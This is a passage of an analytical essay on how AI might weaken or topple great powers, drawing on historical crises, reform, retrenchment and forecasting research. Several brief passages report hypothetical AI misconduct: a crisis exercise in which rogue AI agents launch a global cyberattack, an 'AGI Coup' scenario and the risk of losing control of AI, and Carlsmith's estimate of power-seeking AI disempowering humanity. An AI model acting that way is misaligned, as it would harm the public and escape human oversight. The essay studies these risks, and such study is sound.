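AI could make crises more likely to coincide by leading many institutions to rely on the same few models. Suppose ten banks each use a different model to assess loans, and each model has a 1 per cent chance each year of an error serious enough to make its bank fail. If the errors are independent, all ten banks will almost never fail together. If they all share one model, the chance that they fail together is 1 per cent a year. The average number of bank failures is the same in both cases, so a regulator who checked each bank separately would not notice the difference.

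Ordinary software has already caused failures like this. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. Technicians soon learned how to fix the machines, and most were working again within days. An error in an AI model could take longer to find, because the model might keep giving plausible answers.

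AI could also speed up a panic. Trading programs that react to the same news in the same way could set off another flash crash like the one in 2010. American stock exchanges can limit the damage by pausing trading when the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent in a day, as they did four times in March 2020. Bank withdrawals have no such automatic pause. In March 2023 customers tried to withdraw $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in one day, mostly online. If people let AI agents move their savings to the safest bank, a run could be over before regulators had time to meet.

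A long power cut would be more dangerous, since payments, telephones and water pumps all need electricity. In April 2025 a fault cut power to nearly all of mainland Spain and Portugal. Trains stopped and many shops could take only cash, but power was back almost everywhere by the next morning. Hackers have found it difficult to cause longer power cuts. In December 2015 Russian hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within about six hours by operating switches by hand. Grids that replace such engineers with AI could lose this safeguard.

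### The attacks of autumn 2026

Hackers have used AI much more since September 2026. In November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in attacks that used AI, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) links many of these breaches to AI. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

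The damage has so far been limited. The British centre said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not of a new kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. Japan's figures cover data breaches, which can harm people but do not stop a country from working. The FBI's warning was about attempts on infrastructure, and no AI-assisted attack has yet shut down a great power's electricity grid or payment system.

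A larger attack might do most of its harm through a mistaken response. Predd and colleagues helped run another crisis exercise, held four times, in which rogue AI agents launched a global cyberattack. The participants, who played senior American officials, favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or the AI itself. Many thought the United States was not equipped to handle such an attack.

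The exercise suggests how a cyberattack could lead to something much worse, but not how likely that is. If American cities lost power during a dispute over Taiwan, the president might have to decide whether China was responsible before anyone could be sure.

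## How great powers recover, and how AI could help them

Gorbachev's reforms helped end the Soviet Union, but other governments have used reform to get out of serious trouble. Some gave wealth or power to people who might otherwise have revolted, and raised taxes to pay for it. Some found new sources of growth, and others withdrew from foreign commitments they could no longer afford. AI could make these remedies more affordable, but governments would still have to choose them.

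### Concessions that bought time

*Crises Averted* (Hoyer, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) studies four societies that seemed to be heading for a major crisis but escaped with limited violence. The earliest is the Roman Republic. In 494 BCE the plebeians, citizens from outside the ruling patrician families, occupied a hill near the city to protest their debts and military service. The patricians needed them as soldiers, because Rome was at war in almost every decade. Over the next two centuries the patricians gave the plebeians their own officials, abolished debt bondage and finally let the plebeian assembly make laws. This settlement lasted until 133 BCE, when a group of senators murdered the land reformer Tiberius Gracchus.

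In Britain, the Reform Act of 1832 gave the vote to about one man in five in England and Wales, but very few of them were workers. Hoyer and colleagues also count the Poor Law of 1834 as a concession, which is odd, because it cut spending on the poor and forced many of them into workhouses. Anger at that law helped create the Chartist movement. Parliament rejected all three of the Chartists' great petitions, but in the 1840s it limited the work of women and children in mines and factories and ended the tariffs that kept bread expensive.

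The prime minister, Robert Peel, could afford to cut tariffs because he had brought back income tax in 1842. The tax took about 3 per cent of incomes above £150 a year, far more than a labourer earned. Ending the grain tariffs in 1846 split his Conservative Party, which did not win another majority until 1874.

Chartism faded after 1848, and later governments gave the vote to more men in 1867, 1884 and 1918. Britain has had no revolution since. Reform was only part of the reason. Real wages also began to rise steadily as industry grew, millions emigrated, and the government jailed or transported Chartist leaders. The relief never reached Ireland, then part of the United Kingdom, where about a million people died in the famine of the late 1840s. Most of Ireland left the union in 1922 after a guerrilla war.

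Alexander II of Russia came to the throne in 1855, during the Crimean War, which Russia lost. He told his nobles that it was better to abolish serfdom from above than to wait for the serfs to abolish it from below. In 1861 he freed about 23 million serfs on private estates. To win the nobles' consent, the state paid them for the land the peasants received, and the peasants had to repay the state over 49 years. Many got less land than they had farmed before. Some nobles could not manage without forced labour, and the number of gentry estates fell by 8.4 per cent between 1862 and 1877.

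The economists Andrei Markevich and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya found that ending serfdom raised farm output and improved peasants' nutrition. But in *Does Reform Prevent Rebellion?* (2015), Evgeny Finkel, Scott Gehlbach and Tricia Olsen found that disturbances among former serfs increased sharply after 1861, because the terms disappointed them and nobles controlled how the reform worked locally. Revolutionaries killed Alexander in 1881. After the revolution of 1905 the government cancelled the remaining payments, and the monarchy fell in 1917. Hoyer and colleagues accept that Russia probably delayed its crisis rather than avoided it.

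In the United States, about a quarter of workers were unemployed when Franklin Roosevelt became president in 1933. His New Deal created public jobs for millions of people and regulated the banks. In 1935 it added old-age pensions, unemployment insurance and a legal right to form unions. Federal spending roughly tripled as a share of the economy between 1930 and 1936. The top rate of income tax rose from 25 per cent to 79 per cent, partly under Roosevelt's predecessor.

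The New Deal did not end the Depression, and more than a tenth of workers were still unemployed in 1939. The new pensions and union rights also left out farm and domestic workers, who included most Black workers in the South. But political violence stayed low, and inequality fell and did not start rising again until the 1970s. This relief lasted about forty years, and the pensions have lasted much longer.

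Hoyer and colleagues trace this success to the start of the century, when some of the richest Americans began to support compromise. The banker J. P. Morgan encouraged President Theodore Roosevelt to mediate a coal strike in 1902. John D. Rockefeller Jr. let his employees elect representatives after a bloody conflict at his family's mines in Colorado.

The British and American reforms achieved more than the Russian ones, largely because later governments kept adding to them and had the tax revenue to do so. Russia had large debts after the Crimean War and never followed emancipation with much spending on the peasants. However, Hoyer and colleagues chose these four societies because their crises ended mildly, so the study cannot show how often similar reforms fail. Louis XVI and Gorbachev also attempted reforms, but both ran out of money before the reforms could win them much support.

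### How 168 crises ended

*All Crises are Unhappy in Their Own Way* (Hoyer, Holder and colleagues, 2025) compares 168 crises in CrisisDB, a database covering societies from prehistory to the industrial age. The outcomes varied so much that the researchers concluded there is no typical crisis.

*What factors allow societies to survive a crisis?* (Jehn, 2024) summarises an earlier draft of the study. About half of the crises led to civil war, but only about 5 per cent led to some kind of collapse. The median crisis lasted 22 years, but some ended within a year and others continued for more than two centuries.

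Turchin's *End Times* (2023), which used an earlier version of the database, reports worse outcomes. According to Dissident Voice's *Ages in Turmoil* (2025), 75 per cent of the crises in that book ended in revolution, civil war or both. In 60 per cent, the state ended because a neighbour conquered it or it fragmented. The two sets of figures partly measure different things, since a revolution need not involve a civil war and a state can end without its society collapsing.

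Reform was fairly rare. It followed 65 per cent of the crises that included a revolution, but only 23 per cent of the others. This does not show that revolutions cause useful reform, because new rulers usually change a country's institutions whether or not that helps anyone. More surprisingly, severe crises were no more likely to lead to reform than mild ones, so a government that failed to act on a small problem was no more likely to act once it grew. States with complex administrations also reformed less, as Tainter's theory would suggest.

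*Flattening the curve on societal crisis*, by Hoyer, Francois and colleagues, explains why early reform is so difficult. While inequality is still growing, elites have the most money to share but are also gaining the most from the existing system. By the time they feel threatened, the state may be short of money and the elite too divided to agree on anything.

### Giving up commitments abroad

A state that is losing power can also save money by doing less abroad, a policy known as retrenchment. It can cut its armed forces, rely more on allies and stay out of disputes. Many politicians fear that this would encourage the state's enemies.

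MacDonald and Parent (2011), in *Graceful Decline?*, tested that fear on 18 cases since 1870 in which a great power's economy fell in rank and stayed lower for at least five years. *Resurrecting Retrenchment*, a summary of the study from International Security, reports that between 11 and 15 of these states retrenched. Over five years, declining powers increased their military spending by 2.2 per cent on average, while other great powers increased theirs by 8.4 per cent. The declining states were 26 per cent less likely to start a dispute. War broke out near the change in rank in at most four cases, a much lower share than in Allison's list, which includes only challenges to a ruling power.

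Six of the 15 states that retrenched later regained their rank, and none of the three other states did. But even if retrenchment made no difference and six of the 18 states would have recovered anyway, all six would be among the 15 about 27 per cent of the time. The study is therefore good evidence that retrenchment is common and seldom disastrous, but weak evidence that it restores a state's rank.

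Britain before 1914 shows the benefits and limits of reducing commitments abroad. America's economy had overtaken Britain's in the 1870s, and Germany's was catching up. In 1901 Britain agreed to let the United States alone build and control a canal across Central America. It allied with Japan in 1902 and settled its colonial disputes with France in 1904 and Russia in 1907. These agreements allowed the navy to bring battleships home from distant stations and scrap more than a hundred old ships. Naval spending fell from about £37 million in 1904–05 to about £31 million three years later.

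Britain kept its lead at sea and avoided war with three possible enemies. But Germany saw the agreements with France and Russia as encirclement, and an arms race soon pushed naval spending to about £50 million. Johnson (2017) points out in *Peace and Retrenchment?* that the Liberals who took Britain into the First World War had won power eight years earlier on a promise of "Peace, Retrenchment, and Reform". Retrenchment had reduced the number of Britain's enemies but tied it more closely to the countries it fought beside in the war.

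MacDonald and Parent have since applied their argument to the United States in *The Dynamics of US Retrenchment in the Middle East* (2024), which recommends leaving more of the region's defence to capable local states. Two years later the United States was at war with Iran, so even a sensible retreat can be hard to carry out.

### What AI could add to a state's strength

All of these remedies are easier for a state with money and competent officials. AI could supply some of the money if it speeds up growth and tax revenue keeps pace.

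AI could also help a government collect more of the tax it is already owed. The American tax authority estimates that people and companies failed to pay about $696 billion of tax on time for 2022, or 2.7 per cent of GDP. If AI helped recover a fifth of that, the government would gain about half a per cent of GDP each year without raising tax rates. The actual gain might be smaller, because much of the missing tax is on cash income that leaves few records, and tax evaders can use AI too.

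AI could help public offices handle more cases with the same staff. In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that an early AI assistant helped customer-support workers resolve 14 per cent more problems an hour. The least experienced workers gained most. A benefits office does similar work, although a wrong answer there can leave a family without income.

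Scientific advances can remove a vulnerability. Before the First World War, Germany depended on nitrates from Chile for explosives and fertiliser. German chemists had learned to make ammonia from air by 1913, which let the army keep fighting after a British blockade cut off the nitrates. AI could speed up research and help find similar substitutes for imported fuels or metals. It could also find flaws in the software that runs a country's power grid before an enemy does.

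### Invention or adoption

The country that gains most from AI may be the one that adopts it most widely, even if another country invents the best AI. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that technologies with many uses, such as electricity and computers, change the balance of power mainly through wide adoption. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy by spreading new machine tools through many industries. It trained many ordinary engineers to install and adapt them. In the 1980s Japan led in memory chips and consumer electronics, but American companies made wider use of computers.

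Suppose country A's AI raises the output of any business that uses it by 40 per cent, but only a fifth of the economy uses it. Total output rises by 8 per cent. Country B has an older system that adds only 30 per cent, but three fifths of its economy uses it, so its output rises by 18 per cent.

Experts disagree about whether the United States or China has the advantage in adopting AI. Ding has argued that China is weaker at spreading new technology than at developing it. But most of the experts consulted for *How Might AI Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations?* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023) expected the United States to make the breakthroughs and China perhaps to do better at building AI into its workplaces and weapons. China's factories installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, which supports the second view, though China may not have the same advantage in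 offices, hospitals and small firms.

Adoption of new technology has usually been slow. Electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1900 and only about half by 1920, because owners had to redesign their buildings and working methods to benefit. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan think that AI will follow a similar pattern, and that its abilities will keep improving quickly while people and organisations take much longer to change how they work. They therefore want governments to reform institutions and make society more resilient.

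AGI could weaken this argument, because it could do much of the redesigning and training itself. A RAND model compares rival blocs by how advanced their AI is, how widely they use it, and how much hardware and capital they have. In some simulations the lagging bloc catches up, but in others the gap keeps growing, either because AI speeds up research on better AI or because profits from wide use pay for more investment. Kapoor and his colleagues also take the automation of AI research seriously, but they do not assume it would lead to superintelligence.

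Institutions will probably slow the adoption of AI more in government than in business. A software company can replace its working methods in a few weeks, but a tax office has to follow the law, and an army has to be sure that a new system works before soldiers' lives depend on it.

### Who would gain from AGI

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a RAND report (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), describes eight possible futures. They differ in whether one actor or several develop AGI, and in who gains power from it.

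| Result | Several actors develop AGI | One actor develops AGI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The United States gains | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The New '90s |
| America's rivals gain | Cold War 2 | Authoritarian Advantage |
| Both sides lose power | The Wild Frontier | The AGI Coup |
| Development stops | The Corked Bottle | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

Pavel and colleagues tested the scenarios in 26 interviews, mostly with AI experts. They chose scenarios for the size of their effects, not their likelihood, so the table does not mean that the United States has a one-in-four chance of gaining. It is more useful as a reminder that AGI could weaken both great powers at once, for example by strengthening groups that no state controls.

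*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank CNAS, examines how AGI might turn into national power. A country could gain from faster growth, more influence over the information people see, and new weapons. It could also lose control of the AI or suffer political upheaval at home. Even a country that built AGI first would benefit only where AGI did valuable work more cheaply than the alternatives. CNAS also advises the United States to prepare to copy or steal China's AGI if China builds it first, which suggests that neither country could count on a long lead.

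It also recommends programmes to soften AGI's effects on society. These would serve much the same purpose as the New Deal, and a country made richer by AGI should be able to afford them more easily than the United States could afford the New Deal in the 1930s.

### Stronger states and weaker citizens

Rulers need a reason to make concessions as well as the means. Rome's patricians compromised because they could not fight without plebeian soldiers. If AI removed that kind of dependence, as Kemp and Kulveit's team fear, a state could become harder to overthrow while treating its people no better.

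Medieval Egypt shows that a state can neglect its people and still survive for generations. After plague arrived in 1347, its Mamluk rulers spent heavily on monuments instead of relief, yet they held Egypt until the Ottomans conquered it 170 years later, in 1517. The database team's account, in which this failure led to civil war and soon to the state's collapse, understates how long the Mamluks lasted.

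Elections give rulers a different reason to help. Roosevelt needed votes more than soldiers, and he won 46 of the 48 states in 1936. As long as elections decide who governs the United States, AI could change the army and police without removing the pressure for reform. China's leaders do not face that electoral pressure, so AI could leave them with less reason to compromise.

AI could also cause a great power to decline relative to a rival by helping the rival more. Suppose two countries have equal economies, and AI triples the output of one and doubles that of the other. Both are far richer, but the second now produces two thirds as much as the first. It has fallen behind without any crisis at home, and fear of such a decline could make a country dangerous well before the decline happened.

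Retrenchment would be the safer response, but it takes time. MacDonald and Parent advise declining states to withdraw gradually, since hasty cuts can leave allies exposed. Britain took six years to reach its agreements with the United States, Japan, France and Russia, after seeing its rivals gain for decades. A country that AGI left behind might have only two or three years to decide which allies it could still defend.

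## How historians and forecasters judge the odds

Nobody has a tested method for estimating how likely AI is to bring down a great power. Historians argue from past cases, so their conclusions depend on which cases they think the present resembles. Forecasters give percentages, but usually for narrower events, such as a war over Taiwan, or for much larger ones, such as human extinction.

### The main judgements

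Ferguson ranks geopolitical conflict as the most serious danger from AI, above unemployment and financial instability. He believes a crisis over Taiwan is much closer than most experts assume, though he gives no probability. His main evidence is the early Cold War. He compares America's lead in AI to its early monopoly on atomic bombs. In this comparison, China is in the Soviet Union's position but would face a less restrained American government than the Soviets did. He adds that scientists built a nuclear bomb before a nuclear power station, and that the world now has about 12,300 warheads but only 436 working reactors.

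This history supports arms control, which Ferguson recommends, more than it supports a prediction of war. Neither superpower attacked the other during the American monopoly, and both backed down over Cuba in 1962. Fission is also only one technology. Electricity and computers strengthened armies too, but no great power went to war to stop a rival from acquiring them.

In *When A.I. Comes for the Elites*, Turchin expects AI to cause a "huge destabilizing shock" lasting perhaps a decade, mainly by taking work from graduates. He thinks governments could prevent it but doubts that America's divided politicians will, and says he hopes he is wrong. According to Mother Jones' *An Academic’s Grand Unified Theory on Why Things Are Getting Worse*, he also predicted another five to ten years of American instability even if the country began to fix its problems at once. Turmoil in 2030 would therefore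 fit his theory whether or not AI had caused it.

Turchin is much less worried about China. In the Hoover Institution's *Cliodynamics of End Times* (2024), an interview with Ferguson, he puts a comparable Chinese crisis 30 to 50 years away. China came out of a century of upheaval around 1950, its population of young workers is shrinking, and its people still seem to trust the government. He accepts that unemployment among Chinese graduates is a worrying sign, and that he has studied China less carefully than other countries.

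Kemp thinks self-inflicted collapse is the most likely end for today's global order. He bases this on his study of unequal states, and on nuclear weapons, climate change and AI, which no earlier rulers had to manage. He means the whole interconnected world, so a great power would fall along with everyone else. He declines to give a date, which is honest, but it means nothing in the next few decades could prove him wrong.

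Some economists reject the pessimistic forecasts about jobs. Ferguson cites Steven Davis, who expects AI to create more jobs than it destroys. Davis also thinks the job losses would do less social damage than those from Chinese imports after 2001, because they would be spread more widely across the country. The best evidence for optimism about jobs is that no earlier technology caused lasting mass unemployment. But each of those technologies replaced only some kinds of work, so the record is less reassuring if AI can replace nearly every kind.

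Others warn that the state could become too strong. Reviewing Turchin's *End Times* for Compact, the economist Christian Parenti argues that unrest has given American governments a reason to expand surveillance and censorship, which insecure professionals tend to support. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores how AGI could concentrate the economy and break democratic institutions, but calls this a "tail risk", meaning an unlikely outcome with very large effects. Both describe a danger to citizens more than to the state's survival.

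A more basic objection is that nobody can forecast history at all. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that history depends on what people will discover, and that we cannot know today what we will only discover tomorrow. In 1992, the historian John Lewis Gaddis observed that none of the main theories of international relations had foreseen how the Cold War would end. Popper's argument is strong against detailed predictions about AI but weaker against rough odds, since an insurer can price a policy without knowing which houses will burn down.

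Experts have a poor record even when they give odds. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 experts over about two decades for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The experts did worse than simple statistical rules, and those who explained everything through one big theory did worst. This is a reason to be cautious about Ferguson, Turchin and Kemp, who all rely heavily on a favourite theory or analogy.

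### Few cases and doubtful comparisons

Forecasters usually start with a base rate, which is how often an event has happened in similar cases. The base rate for the end of a great power can vary several-fold depending on which cases they count.

| Comparison group | What happened | Chance that a state ends within a decade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Premodern states | About half ended within 200 years | 3.4% |
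| States on a map of 1816 | About half have disappeared | 3.2% |
| Great powers in 1914 | 2 of 9 had disappeared by the early 1920s | 22% |
| Nuclear-armed great powers since 1945 | 1 of 5 ended | 2.7% |

The figure for 1816 comes from Fazal's *State Death*. The last row counts the United States, the Soviet Union (later Russia), Britain, France and China, each from its first nuclear test. Together they have been nuclear powers for about 360 years, and only the Soviet Union ended in that time. With only one event, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the rate runs from 0.07 to 14 per cent a decade, even assuming the risk was the same for every country in every year.

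Nuclear-armed states are still the closest match for the United States and China, because no enemy can safely conquer them. The older groups contain more cases, but their countries were much poorer and most lived by farming. No state in the table faced AGI. Modern states are also vulnerable in some ways that ancient states were not. Jessica Mörsdorf and colleagues estimated that losing fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation and machinery would cut the world's crop yields by 35 to 50 per cent, and few farmers in rich countries still know how to plough with animals.

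A second problem is choosing cases by their outcome. In *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, Turchin and Korotayev (2020) list about twenty studies that support their theory. All of them concern crises, although the one in Chartist Britain did not lead to revolution. Suppose a surplus of would-be elites preceded all 20 crises in a study but also occurred in 60 quiet periods. A country with that surplus would then have only a one-in-four chance of a crisis. Researchers can't calculate that chance without studying quiet periods as carefully as crises.

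Researchers also have to turn patchy old records into numbers. In 2019 Turchin and others used the Seshat database to argue in *Nature* that belief in gods who punish wrongdoing appeared only after societies had become large. Bret Beheim and colleagues found that 61 per cent of the entries on such beliefs were blank, and that the Seshat team had counted the blanks as evidence that the beliefs were absent. The team retracted the article in 2021 but later reached a similar conclusion with revised data. Researchers studying collapse could easily make the same mistake by treating a missing tax record as evidence that a state was solvent.

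### Turchin's 2010 forecast

Turchin's forecast about the United States is the best-known attempt to test a theory of political breakdown by predicting future events. In early 2010 the journal *Nature* asked scientists what they expected from the next decade. Turchin had recently built a model of political stress, and he recalls in *The Science behind My Forecast for 2020* (Turchin 2020) that its results for the United States scared him. In a short letter, he predicted that the United States and western Europe would probably become less stable over the decade. He gave no figures for the expected unrest and did not predict that any state would fall.

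Ten years later Turchin and Andrey Korotayev checked his forecast, using a database of news reports to count riots and peaceful demonstrations against the government, each involving roughly 100 people or more. In the United States both had become rare by 2010 and then rose about tenfold. Britain, France, Italy and Spain also had sharp increases. The data ended in 2018, before the pandemic and the protests over the police killing of George Floyd.

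Turchin deserves credit for this forecast, because unrest had been declining for decades and well-known writers such as Steven Pinker were explaining why violence had fallen. But the test was easy, because unrest was so low in 2010 that it had little room to fall further. After 2010, peaceful demonstrations in America outnumbered riots by about five to one, whereas riots had been more common in the 1960s. Peaceful protest can be a sign that people still expect their government to listen.

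The theory may also have been right for the wrong reasons. Unrest rose at about the same time in all five countries, but researchers had full models of only the United States and Britain. A shared cause, such as the 2008 financial crisis or the spread of smartphones, might explain the timing better than each country's supply of would-be elites. The letter to *Nature* also noted that American violence had peaked around 1870, 1920 and 1970, and suggested that another peak might be due. Turchin and Korotayev leave this fifty-year cycle out of their model. Both the cycle and the theory pointed to trouble around 2020, so the rise in unrest is not evidence for one over the other.

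Turchin set himself a stricter test in January 2017. In *A Quantitative Prediction for Political Violence in the 2020s*, he predicted more than 100 deadly events in the United States over five years and more than five deaths per million people. He wrote that structural-demographic theory would be wrong "if violence doesn't exceed these thresholds by 2025."

In *Revisiting a 2017 Prediction* (2026), Turchin reports that the latest five-year count had "just exceeded" 100 events and calls the prediction fulfilled. He does not mention the threshold for deaths, which the country almost certainly missed by far. That threshold was five deaths per million Americans, or about 1,700 in total, so a hundred events would have had to kill an average of 17 people each. The deadliest American mass shooting of those years, at a school in Uvalde, Texas, killed 21. Turchin had warned in 2017 that one huge attack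 could distort the death count and that doctors now save more gunshot victims. These are good reasons to prefer the count of events, but he knew them when he chose the threshold.

The violence also took a different form from the one Turchin's theory emphasises, in which frustrated elites organise the discontented. He notes that individuals acting alone now dominate the count. The count includes shooting rampages, and a reader of his blog estimated in 2017 that the country was probably already having about 70 every five years. Some attackers have little interest in politics. Liberal Currents' *The Return of Political Violence* lists personal grievances among attackers' common motives and notes that some are suicidal.

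Parenti objects that Turchin never settles who counts as an elite. *End Times* starts with the richest tenth of Americans but later includes anyone with military, economic, administrative or ideological power, which could cover a general or an online influencer. Some of Turchin's rebels also weren't frustrated. Fidel Castro was a planter's son with good prospects as a lawyer, and the television host Tucker Carlson had a very successful career. Worse, in Parenti's view, Turchin has no theory of the state and pays more attention to struggling professionals than to the billionaires who Parenti thinks really rule. Persuasion's *There Is No Surplus Elite in America* accepts that the country is in turmoil but denies that a surplus of elites explains it.

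Turchin's forecast is decent evidence that he can spot rising tension, but hardly any evidence about the fall of a great power. The American state survived the decade he warned about, including the attack on the Capitol in January 2021.

### Surveys, tournaments and markets

Goldstone also helped build a more conventional model. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010) used only four facts about each country: its type of government, its infant mortality, conflict in neighbouring states and official discrimination against minorities. In data from 1955 to 2003, it distinguished stable countries from those that would face a civil war or similar crisis two years later, with over 80 per cent accuracy.

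Because crises are rare, even a model with 80 per cent accuracy gives mostly false warnings. Suppose 5 of 165 countries are heading for a crisis. A model that classifies 80 per cent of each group correctly will flag 4 of those 5, but also 32 of the other 160, so only one warning in nine will be correct. Partial democracies with bitter factions had the highest risk. In 2020 Polity, the project that supplied the scores for type of government, briefly rated the United States just below its threshold for a democracy. A disputed judgement by a few researchers could therefore have moved a great power into a higher-risk category.

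Other forecasts come from asking people directly. In 2017 the journalist Thomas Ricks informally polled national-security experts for *Foreign Policy* on the chance of a second American civil war. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, regularly surveys strategists about the next ten years. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament brought together specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-term questions. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023.

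| Forecast | Event | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ricks, 2017 | American civil war within 10 to 15 years | About 35% |
| Atlantic Council, 2022 (167 respondents) | Russia breaks up by 2033 | 40% of respondents expected it |
| Atlantic Council, 2024 (357 respondents) | World war within ten years | 40% of respondents expected it |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2022 (89 superforecasters, 80 specialists) | AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, by 2100 | Median 2.1% for superforecasters, 12% for AI specialists |
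| Same tournament | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Median 0.4% for superforecasters, 3% for AI specialists |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe loss of human control | Median 5% or 10%, depending on wording |

None of these studies covered how likely AI is to cause the fall of a great power. Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, came closest. In October 2023 they asked 118 AI researchers and 396 American voters about 18 possible harms "in the next decade or two". These included an AI arms race leading to direct military conflict between the United States and China, a global financial meltdown, and a collapse of civilisation ending in "global anarchy". Both groups considered a collapse of civilisation much less likely than economic harm, and voters rated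 the risks higher overall. The AI researchers who answered were a small and possibly unusual share of the 8,000 the team had emailed.

The Atlantic Council's figures show the share of people who expect a war, which is easy to misread as the chance of war. If 40 of 100 strategists think a war is 60 per cent likely and the other 60 think it is 10 per cent likely, 40 per cent expect a war, but the group's average estimate is 30 per cent.

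We also cannot convert the tournament's figures for catastrophe into odds that a great power will collapse, because a state can survive mass deaths. The Soviet Union lost about 14 per cent of its people in the Second World War and emerged as a superpower. Extinction would end every state, so the tournament's extinction estimates do set a minimum for those odds. But the participants badly underestimated AI's progress. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and AI specialists gave it 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025. The participants may have misjudged AI's dangers too, though not necessarily by underestimating them.

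Prediction markets, where people bet on events, are better suited to next year's election than to a collapse decades away. Suppose a market puts the chance of a great power's collapse within 20 years at 5 per cent, and a trader is sure the chance is 1 per cent. The trader can pay 95 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if there is no collapse, a return of about a quarter of a per cent a year. A government bond offers far more, so few traders will bother to correct the price. People who bet on a collapse may also doubt that they would be paid if it happened.

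Ferguson thinks at least one AI forecasting system is now as good as the best human forecasters. Such systems should improve predictions about events that happen often, but they have as few collapses of nuclear-armed states to learn from as people do.

### Multiplying uncertain steps

Another way to estimate the odds is to divide a route to collapse into steps and multiply their probabilities. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did this for a related danger, the permanent disempowerment of humanity by AI, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). The first of his six steps was that people would be able to build advanced AI agents by 2070, and the second was that they would have strong incentives to do so. He put the probabilities at 65, 80, 40, 65, 40 and 95 per cent, each assuming that the earlier steps had happened, which gives a total of about 5 per cent. He later raised this estimate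 to more than 10 per cent.

The same method works for a great power. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that AI investment crashes within ten years, a 30 per cent chance that a crash causes a banking crisis, a 20 per cent chance that a banking crisis paralyses the government, and a 10 per cent chance that paralysis costs the country its place as a great power. The chance of the whole route is

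0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.003, or 0.3 per cent.

These numbers are only illustrations, and small errors in them compound quickly. Doubling the probability of every step would raise the answer to 4.8 per cent, while halving each one would lower it to about 0.02 per cent.

Even if any one route to collapse is unlikely, the total risk may not be small. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that blocking one route to catastrophe leaves others open, and that different routes may share the same vulnerabilities. If a crash, public debt, job loss, environmental damage and war each had a separate 0.3 per cent chance of bringing down the country, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 1.5 per cent.

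A weakness that affects several steps raises the odds further. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that the country's politics are too divided for its government to respond well. If they are, the last three steps have chances of 60, 50 and 30 per cent. Otherwise, the chances are 20, 10 and about 3 per cent. The average chance of each step is the same as before, but the higher chances now occur together.

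| | Unrelated steps | Steps with a shared vulnerability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One route | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Five similar routes | 1.5% | 5.3% |

Nearly all of the 5.3 per cent risk comes from the case in which politics are badly divided. The risk is about 21 per cent in that case and about 0.2 per cent otherwise. In this example, a country that overcame its political divisions would reduce its risk from all five routes at once, even if it could not make an AI crash less likely.
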